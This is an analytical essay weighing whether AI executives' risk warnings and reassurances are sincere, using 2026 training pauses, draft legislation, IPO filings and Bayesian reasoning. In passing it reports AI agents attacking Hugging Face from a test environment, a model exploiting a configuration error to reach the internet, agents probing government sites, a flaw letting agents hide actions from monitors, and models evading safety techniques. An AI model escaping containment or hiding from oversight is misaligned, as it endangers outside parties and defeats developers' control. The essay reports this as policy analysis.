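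Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that lobbyists don't open by asking for everything they want. But a company's own draft tends to anchor the negotiation, and he took the draft as a sign of how little Anthropic would settle for. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a considerably stricter outline.

| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's outline, November 2026 |
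| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| When | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| State laws | Overrides some | Remain free to go further in most areas |
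| Pace of development | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |

Cimino's account can explain the last row, since the waiting period was a new idea. It explains the other rows less well, because licensing evaluators and letting an agency block a product are old ideas. Public criticism probably changed Anthropic's position, which counts against the claim that the company had wanted strict rules all along. The change also suggests that Anthropic cares enough about its reputation among safety advocates to risk some money for it, at least in an essay, though a revised bill would be better evidence of this.

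### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

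The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and it fixed the flaws they found (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Training restarted on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which would mean it began several days before OpenAI announced it.

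These pauses probably hurt OpenAI somewhat. Liu (2026) reports in *“Slamming on the Brakes,” OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a Chinese-language article for Yicai, that Altman expected the first pause to delay later releases, though not the next release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown by only 18%, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion.

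Liu reports that some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, suspecting that a lab could use "safety" to explain a training run that was going badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. Both pauses also followed embarrassing incidents. A company whose software has just broken into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why, even if it doesn't fear catastrophe. The pauses are therefore only modest evidence of sincerity, though they count against the idea that OpenAI would never delay anything for safety.

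Outside inspection can reduce the doubt. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters noted that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to let the evaluators publish the findings.

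### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's record in June was less impressive. According to a timeline by The Next Web, it filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June, and released Claude Fable 5, which topped the major benchmarks, on 9 June. Anthropic did not promise in the paper to slow down alone.

Anthropic went a little further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. He wanted the time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing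 stronger models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasoning is about how far the delay might set Anthropic back in the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, estimated how much extra time it would give everyone else. Its model suggested that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

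The delay has so little effect because research continues while the run is on hold. Anthropic's other commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones, would have a larger effect if the company kept to it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

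| Measure | Event postponed | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
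| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

All these figures come from one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so they aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and small estimates help its case. Even so, the true figures would have to be several times higher than these estimates for Anthropic's measures to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

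Anthropic may have lost less from the delay than Amodei implies, given that its shares rose almost 16% on the day. Moving 100 researchers is harder to dismiss as a sacrifice, because the company gives up the other work they would have done, although better alignment also makes a model easier to sell. Overall, the sacrifice looks real but small, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who believes in the danger and also wants to keep competing.

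The small size of the sacrifice doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves his own warning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee letter from July that now has 1,386 signatures, points out that competition makes it hard for any lab to slow down alone. But a lab that cared only about profit would give the same reason for carrying on, so a refusal to stop alone is weak evidence either way. A refusal would be more informative if rivals had offered to stop too.

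### Computing purchases since September

Anthropic kept buying computing power after Amodei called for a slowdown, and its series of deals with SpaceX continued into October. OpenAI doesn't have to publish its contracts while it is private, so its purchases are harder for outsiders to track.

The purchases show that Anthropic doesn't expect a slowdown to ruin its business. They are weaker evidence for Cowen's view that the lab chiefs worry more about winning than about safety. Amodei has never proposed that labs should own fewer chips, and a lab can use new capacity to serve customers while it waits to train. Safety work also needs computing power, as OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring suggests. Most of Anthropic's contracts would still look sensible if it had to wait 60 or even 90 days between models.

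If Anthropic had not bought the capacity, Amazon or SpaceX could probably have sold it to another lab, because demand was high in 2026. Anthropic would then have slowed itself down without slowing frontier AI development. This is a good argument for a company that fears its rivals are careless, but also a convenient one, because it would justify buying any amount. Someone testing it could ask Anthropic how it divides the new capacity between training, safety work and customers, and whether the share for training fell after September.

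## What executives tell different audiences at different times

Huang, Altman and Amodei have discussed AI's dangers with investors, legislators, journalists and colleagues, sometimes within the same month. If two of an executive's statements conflict, he may have learned something in between, adapted to a different audience or acquired a new financial stake. New evidence is the most likely explanation when people with different interests change their minds at about the same time. An executive who adapts to his audience will say different things to different people in the same period. A new stake is the strongest explanation when his finances changed shortly before his opinion did and the evidence stayed the same.

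### Huang in September 2026

Dina thought that Huang's position had hardened over several weeks. According to Dina, Huang said in August that AI companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, then told CBS News in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030.

The August date is wrong. On 14 September, at the All-In Summit, Huang made the remark about pausing, as Scribner (2026) reported for Axios that day in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. Stanciuc (2026) placed the remark at the same event in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, written for the outlet that later published Dina's article. CBS released its excerpt only four days after the summit.

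| Date in 2026 | Audience | What Huang said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week of 7 September | Investors at a Goldman Sachs conference | "What better way to create demand than to create a problem", about alarm over AI and cybersecurity |
| 14 September | Technology investors at the All-In Summit | Companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control |
| 15 September | Business customers at a software conference | AI needs no new laws |
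| 18 September | Television viewers, on CBS | There is a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 |
| 23 September | Listeners to a New York Times podcast | Labs that can't contain their experiments should shut down |

Huang probably didn't change his mind in those four days. He had already told the summit that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science". He also opposed slowing down, and argued that a loss of control at one company wouldn't mean that AI itself was uncontrollable, according to *Jensen Huang Holds Public Call with Trump* (Hwang Se-woong, 2026), a Korean-language report for iNews24. On 23 September, after the CBS interview, he went further than pausing and told the columnist Ezra Klein that if labs had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). All these statements fit the view that AI is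 controllable in general and that a company that can't control its own product should stop.

Huang's 0% figure also covers only the chance of the world ending by 2030, as Hong quotes him. Kokotajlo's 80% has no such deadline, so comparing the two figures exaggerates how far apart the men are. Zero is still an odd estimate for an engineer to give. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its chips and 20% into designing them, which it presumably wouldn't do if it thought the chance of a serious fault was zero.

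Huang's tone varied with his audience. When Trump phoned him on stage and called the danger a hoax, Huang agreed and said he had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). At the same event, he praised Coxon's courage in resigning from Anthropic and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. Trump's administration decides which chips Nvidia may export, so Huang had reason not to argue with the president in public.

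The remark to Goldman Sachs's investors is harder to reconcile with the CBS interview. He joked that any company would want its market to be "hysterical" about its product, but on television he called frightening people irresponsible. He may have been mocking the companies that sell security rather than recommending the tactic. Even so, he presented fear as a source of demand when speaking to investors, but not when speaking to the public.

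A change in Huang's stake explains little of his position, because he was equally dismissive in November 2023, when Nvidia was worth about $1.2 trillion, less than a quarter of its value in September 2026. But his financial interest favored the same position at both times, so his consistency can't show whether it influenced him.

### Huang's claim that the labs want relief from the law

Huang argues that existing law is enough because a company that sells an unsafe product already faces civil and possibly criminal liability. According to Roach (2026), *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he does not oppose regulation as such but regards the labs' fears as a distraction. He told CBS that the labs were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" and weren't really asking for more laws. He told Klein that he had never heard a chief executive ask for relief from antitrust or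 product liability law to pace himself.

Huang is right about antitrust law, since Amodei asked for a waiver. He is partly right about liability. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill in the spring of 2026 that would have shielded developers from some claims over mass harm, but Anthropic opposed it, and Amodei later wrote that labs should stay liable for carelessness. Huang is wrong that the labs aren't asking for more laws, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for a federal safety law. He could reasonably reply that a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws is a form of relief.

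Liability and the advice "don't ship the product" also don't address harm that occurs during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, before OpenAI had released them. Huang says a lab should shut down if it can't contain its experiments, but he leaves the lab to decide whether it has lost control. Klein objected to trusting the labs to police themselves.

In a concession that partly answers this objection, Huang supported a proposal in the AI employees' letter for outside safety auditors, who could discover a danger that would come to light under existing law only after an accident. He also said that most labs put about 80% of their effort into capability, that he expected the balance to flip, and that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

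Together, these forecasts would imply some slowdown in capability work. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of computing, 80 for capability and 20 for evaluation. If evaluation grows tenfold to 200 units and makes up 80% of the total, the lab uses 250 units and capability gets only 50. The lab does 37.5% less capability work but needs two and a half times as many chips. Huang was describing effort in one forecast and computing in the other, so he may not have meant them to be combined. Still, a chip maker has an obvious reason to prefer safety through more testing to safety through less training. In the same interview, he predicted that the world's need for computing might grow a billionfold, according to *Jensen Huang: AI Doomsday Talk Goes Too Far* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn.

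### Altman's early views in public and in private

Altman's position has changed more than Huang's, and he has held it in more varied circumstances.

| Date | Audience | Altman's position | His stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February and March 2015 | Readers of his blog | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity, and governments should regulate it | None in OpenAI, which didn't exist |
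| May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee | A new agency should license the most capable models | He ran a company worth nearly $30 billion but had no shares in it |
| May 2025 | A US Senate committee | Requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | He ran a company worth $300 billion that needed far more data centres |
| September 2026 | The public | The labs should slow down together | He ran a company that was considering when to sell shares |

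In the March 2015 post, he suggested that beyond a certain point, governments might require a human to approve each step in a program's self-improvement. The labs were discussing a similar idea eleven years later. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in technology generally but not in a particular AI lab.

Court records from *Musk v. OpenAI* show some of what Altman was saying in private. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024 over its move away from being a non-profit, and the case made years of emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed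 a project whose technology would belong to the world and whose staff would earn what they might at a start-up. He said the project would "aggressively support" all regulation.

His private view in 2015 therefore matched his public one, which makes it hard to argue that he invented the fear for publicity. But in the email he had already taken the profitable step from fearing AI to proposing to build it, and he planned to pay people well for the work.

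Musk's emails show a similar mixture of fear and rivalry. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what would happen if it won. He had no audience to impress, so the email supports the view that these men were sincerely afraid, but it also fits Cowen's account of their rivalry.

Altman's colleagues, who knew him far better than any outsider judging his statements today, had trouble working out his motives. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman about who should control a planned for-profit company. They told Altman they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. "Your stated reasons have changed", they wrote, and they asked whether artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation.

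Brockman's private diary from the same year includes the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That fits Hedley's memory of a Brockman preoccupied with raising money and winning. The diary is stronger evidence than a recollection because Brockman wrote it at the time and didn't expect anyone to read it. But it is evidence of Brockman's motives, not Altman's, and Brockman could also have feared extinction while wanting a billion dollars. Lawyers on both sides chose which documents to highlight, so embarrassing lines are probably overrepresented in the published record.

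### Altman's changes of position since 2023

In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Time then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category. Altman could have believed that licensing was wise and the European rules were clumsy. But he was also more enthusiastic about the regulation that was less likely to happen, since there was no bill to create the American licence and the European rules were about to become law.

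In May 2025 he told a different Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. New evidence doesn't explain this change, because it pointed to greater risk. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Altman's audience and his stake had both changed. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed heavy regulation. Trump had returned to office, and in January Altman had stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. The company's value had risen about tenfold since the 2023 hearing, so a regulator able to delay a release could now cost it far more. These changes in politics and money explain Altman's reversal better than his argument that heavy rules would help China win. Competition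 from Chinese labs had increased since 2023, but a licensing system could have taken that into account.

New evidence is a much better explanation for Altman's September 2026 support for a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies that summer, and people with different interests, including Hassabis and employees of several labs, had also become more worried or more willing to act. Altman repeated the warning abroad. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the United Nations about AI's risks to humanity. Commercial interest may still have influenced the timing, since Altman endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours and would have looked reckless if he hadn't.

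OpenAI's safety explanation for delaying its share sale is less convincing because, as Jeong noted, the company was already considering a delay in June over its valuation. Both reasons could be genuine, since it was only considering a delay then and the summer's incidents may have decided it. However, postponing a share sale doesn't make any model safer. The best argument for linking the delay to safety is that a private company can pause training more easily, because it can accept a bad quarter without its share price collapsing.

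OpenAI had financial problems before its safety incidents became a public issue, so its financial stake is the more likely explanation for the delay. If OpenAI later sells shares as soon as investors will pay more, whatever the state of its safety work, the safety explanation will look like an excuse.

### Amodei before the share sale

Amodei's estimate of the danger has been fairly stable since he first gave a number. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. He gave that range for a civilisation-wide catastrophe in 2023, and was still saying 25% in 2025. Anthropic's value rose from a few billion dollars in 2023 to more than a trillion in November 2026. If his stake had pushed his estimate up or down, one might expect the estimate to have changed more, though an executive may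 also find it awkward to change a number he has repeated for years.

He also told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, so adopting them suggests that he believed the forecast.

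Anthropic's stated attitude to its own pace of AI development changed the most. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it didn't wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said that in 2022 it had used the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. By October 2026, its business plan was to have AI improve AI. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of the plan in the S-1, where Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed.

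Anthropic's new financial stake explains this change at least as well as the new evidence it can cite. By 2026 the company had customers, thousands of employees and enormous computing bills. The evidence is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without waiting for anyone. A lab that held back afterwards would have lost influence as well as revenue, but that argument assumes Anthropic ought to be influential, which is the belief its founders have most reason to hold.

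### The S-1's warnings to investors

On 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing, Anthropic published the S-1 for its share sale. The company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said people within Anthropic shared the concern. It also warned that its systems might act harmfully at scale without human involvement, and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe even if the whole industry combined its resources.

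The risk section of Anthropic's filing was unusually long. It took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is a poor measure of how much a company fears its technology. Quantinuum's risk section had 50,400 words, and few people see its quantum computers as a threat to humanity.

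Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could cost it money. The possible consequences it listed included "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If Anthropic's warnings were mainly meant to win favourable regulation, they had not worked well so far. In February, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. The dispute was about how the government might use AI, not about extinction, so it only partly supports Anthropic's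 warning to investors.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its S-1. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated aligning its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he concludes that it wouldn't slow down on its own.

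Ortutay quotes Anthropic's filing, in which the company wrote that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and so hurt its business. In September, Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet. Both statements are about AI outpacing its safeguards, but a reader of the filing might imagine only poor short-term financial results.

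The filing came only six weeks after the essay, and Amodei already owned his shares when he wrote the essay, so the best explanation for the difference in tone is the audience. An essay meant to persuade governments has to sound urgent, while investors want to know what will happen to their money. Anthropic could hardly have hoped to hide the danger from investors, because the essay had been in newspapers around the world.

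The understatement about costs is potentially more serious because investors had less chance of finding the information elsewhere. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. If Mowshowitz read the S-1 correctly, the company had led investors not to expect it to take such a step on its own. The shares rose that day, so investors had little reason to complain, but they might have reacted differently to a costlier delay.

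### Why a filing is weak evidence of belief

US law gives companies a strong reason to list every risk they can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money on shares bought in a public offering can sue the company if it left out an important fact, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. The company faces no penalty for warning about something that never happens.

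Suppose a lawyer thinks a certain danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and leading to $10 billion in claims. Leaving it out of the company's risk disclosures would have an expected cost of $1 million, while adding a paragraph might cost a few thousand dollars. She will advise including it even if everyone at the company considers it far-fetched. The securities regulator tries to limit such additions by asking for a short summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's section was six times that length.

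Nobody could sue Anthropic after human extinction, so the company probably had another reason to mention that risk in its S-1. Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly given odds of up to 25%, and investors who lost money after a smaller disaster could have accused the company of leaving out what he believed. His earlier warnings made some mention of the risk almost unavoidable, so its inclusion is little additional evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger.

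Statements about what has already happened are more informative than statements about what could happen, because a company can get into trouble for inventing a fact but not for listing an imaginary risk. US courts have also let shareholders sue when a company described a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred, as in a case against Facebook over its users' data. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code, increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from making up the last claim.

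### What other large companies disclose

If securities law alone explained Anthropic's warnings, other companies that build powerful AI should have issued similar ones. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked 539 public documents from 200 companies, including every company's annual report, for 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample comprised the world's 100 largest companies by stock market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked its classifications.

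Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none. Companies most often mentioned discrimination, followed by weapons and cyberattacks. The most relevant comparison for Anthropic is with the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Share of the 13 general-purpose AI developers that acknowledged it |
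| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 15% |
| Racing to develop AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0% |

Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. None acknowledged the danger of an AI race, which has been central to Amodei's warnings since 2017.

Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the opinions of 272 experts on AI risk. The risks that experts considered most severe weren't the ones that companies mentioned most. The correlation was −0.16, but the comparison covered too few risks to distinguish this from no relationship. The result is consistent with companies playing down the worst dangers, but a company may also leave out a risk because it doesn't believe in it or thinks it is somebody else's responsibility. The experts had chosen to work on AI risk, so they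 may have been more worried about it than other researchers.

The sample left out Anthropic and OpenAI because neither was a listed company at the time. Most of the documents also predate the incidents of summer 2026, and many of the companies don't sell shares in the United States. The sample included only 13 developers, so one more company writing about misalignment would have raised the figure from 15% to 23%. Still, the law evidently didn't force most large AI developers to write about misalignment. Anthropic's warnings to investors were milder than Amodei's essays but blunter than what its larger competitors had published.

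### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports that assess the dangers of its own models. These should be better evidence of what the company believes than a filing written by securities lawyers. METR, one of the evaluators that had reviewed OpenAI's internal system, examined Anthropic's August 2026 report and concluded in November that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

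In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible if the danger is real, but it means readers can't check the estimate.

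The report conflicts with what Amodei told the public weeks later, when he gave this acceleration as one of his two main reasons for a slowdown. New evidence may explain part of the difference, since the acceleration was recent and a report published in August relies on data from before then.

The company also had reasons to be cautious in August. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and crossing it is serious for a company about to sell shares. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. But it said it had based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

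That wording is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, which concerned progress that had already happened. Both could be right if the threshold measures something different from METR's tests. If they measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic described this progress to investors as a future possibility after METR had already found it inside the company.

An executive who exaggerated the danger for profit would have had strong reason to advertise the acceleration in August, since it makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and frightening. The understatement is evidence against the view that money leads Anthropic to play up the danger, at least in its technical reports. It fits better with the weaker version of the opposite view, in which a company that warns about AI in general says less about its own models when an admission might bring new obligations. Haste or excessive caution about uncertain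 data could also have caused the error. Anthropic's next risk report will be easier to judge, because METR has now told the company that it understated the acceleration.

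## How to weigh a statement from someone with money at stake

Huang told CBS News that predictions of the end of the world made no sense to him. According to Hong, he said the people who make them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what their motives were. Many of Huang's critics reason similarly when they dismiss his optimism because he sells chips.

Someone who rejects a claim because of its source commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A pharmacist who profits from selling aspirin has a motive to tell customers that it relieves headaches, but the claim is still true.

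Huang's remark also resembles a mistake that the writer C. S. Lewis called "Bulverism", assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining his error. Huang inferred the hidden motive from his belief that the warnings are false, so he can't use the motive as evidence that they are false. He also gave CBS some real arguments that deserve an answer regardless of his financial stake, for example that AI safety is mainly an engineering problem.

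### When the listener has to take the speaker's word

A speaker's motive matters when the listener can't check a claim and has to rely on the speaker. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so they don't need to trust the person who wrote it, even if that person stands to win a prize. But a jury didn't see the accident and has to rely on witnesses, so it matters if a witness will receive a share of the damages.

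The claims in Amodei's September essay differ in how much readers have to trust him. They don't have to trust him about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed it and METR investigated it. They have to trust him more when he writes that AI has sped up since the summer, because the best evidence is inside the labs. His forecast that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months depends mostly on his judgement, and he presented it as a worry. His shares therefore matter a good deal when weighing the forecast, though they hardly matter for what he says about the attack.

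Any lawyer can examine Huang's argument that existing law already covers unsafe AI. But he gave no calculation for his "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030, so that estimate is only as reliable as his judgement.

A speaker with money at stake can still mislead people with facts they can check, by choosing which facts to show them. In a comment on the July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Other researchers can rerun such tests. But they don't measure how much the same agents would help defenders, and someone who sells AI security tools might mention only that help. So even a reader who can check every fact should ask what the other side would add.

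### Putting numbers on a motive

Bayes' rule determines how much a statement should change a listener's mind. The listener needs a starting estimate of the chance that the danger is serious, called a prior, and two other probabilities: the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the danger were serious (a), and the chance that he would make it if the danger were not serious (b).

new estimate = (a × prior) ÷ (a × prior + b × (1 − prior))

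Suppose the listener starts with a 30% chance that the danger is serious. A neutral expert would offer reassurance with probability 0.2 if it were serious and 0.9 if it weren't. If she does, the new estimate is:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 9%

The table repeats the calculation for speakers with different incentives. All the probabilities are invented.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the danger is serious | Chance of saying it if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
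| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral expert reassures | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Neutral expert warns | 0.8 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Someone paid to reassure reassures | 0.8 | 0.99 | 26% |
| Someone paid to reassure warns | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Someone who profits by warning warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Someone who profits by warning reassures | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |

The person paid to reassure would do so almost regardless of the facts, so his reassurance only lowers the estimate from 30% to 26%. His warning raises it to 90%, more than the neutral expert's warning does, because he would almost never give one without a strong reason. Readers therefore need to know whether a speaker's incentive favours or opposes his statement, not just that he has one.

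But the 90% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that he would give a false alarm only 1% of the time. If the true figure were 5%, because he might also warn after quarrelling with his employer, the estimate would fall to 63%.

Often the listener doesn't know whether a speaker loses or profits by warning. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and he warns. The rule gives 44%, much closer to the 39% for a speaker who profits than to the 90% for one who loses. People who profit by warning give far more of the warnings, so hearing one makes it more likely that the speaker is one of them.

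Several weak warnings can add up, but only if the speakers reached their views independently. Ten independent warnings from people who profit from them would raise the estimate from 30% to 96%. If nine of the ten had copied the first, the estimate would rise only to 39%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for Huang or Amodei, so a listener has to estimate them from what else is known about the speaker. There are five practical ways to do this.

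### What the statement cost

People usually give more weight to a statement against interest, which is one that harms the speaker. US courts mostly exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit a statement against interest if the person who made it is unavailable to testify, on the theory that people seldom invent things that harm them.

Kokotajlo's refusal in 2024 to promise not to disparage OpenAI is a good example because he stood to lose money specifically for keeping his freedom to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition that May after the press reported it, so the refusal may have cost him nothing. It is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

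Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a little harder to interpret. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He lost the shares by leaving, not by speaking, and they were already gone when he posted his warning. But someone who merely wanted attention, or was tired of the job, could have waited two months and left with some shares, so his early departure suggests that he meant what he wrote.

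He still has shares in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness as Anthropic. Those shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning, so owning them makes him more believable. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone trying to do the company as much damage as possible would have left out.

The weakness of this test is that someone who gives something up may gain something else. Coxon's thread had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), and a 27-year-old with that audience can expect book offers and invitations to speak. Forlini complains that Coxon didn't explain what anyone should do about the danger, which makes his warning less useful but no less likely to be true.

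A sacrifice also shows only that the speaker is sincere. People have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

### Whether the opinion survives a change of stake

If a person's stake disappears or reverses and his opinion stays the same, the opinion probably didn't depend on the stake. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, five years after leaving OpenAI, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Whatever effect OpenAI's shares had on his judgement in 2020, they are unlikely to explain that statement.

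But Christiano still had a stake after he left OpenAI. He founded a research organisation devoted to making AI safe, which would have little purpose if AI were already safe. Most people who leave a lab over safety take similar work, so their income still depends on AI being dangerous, though they earn much less.

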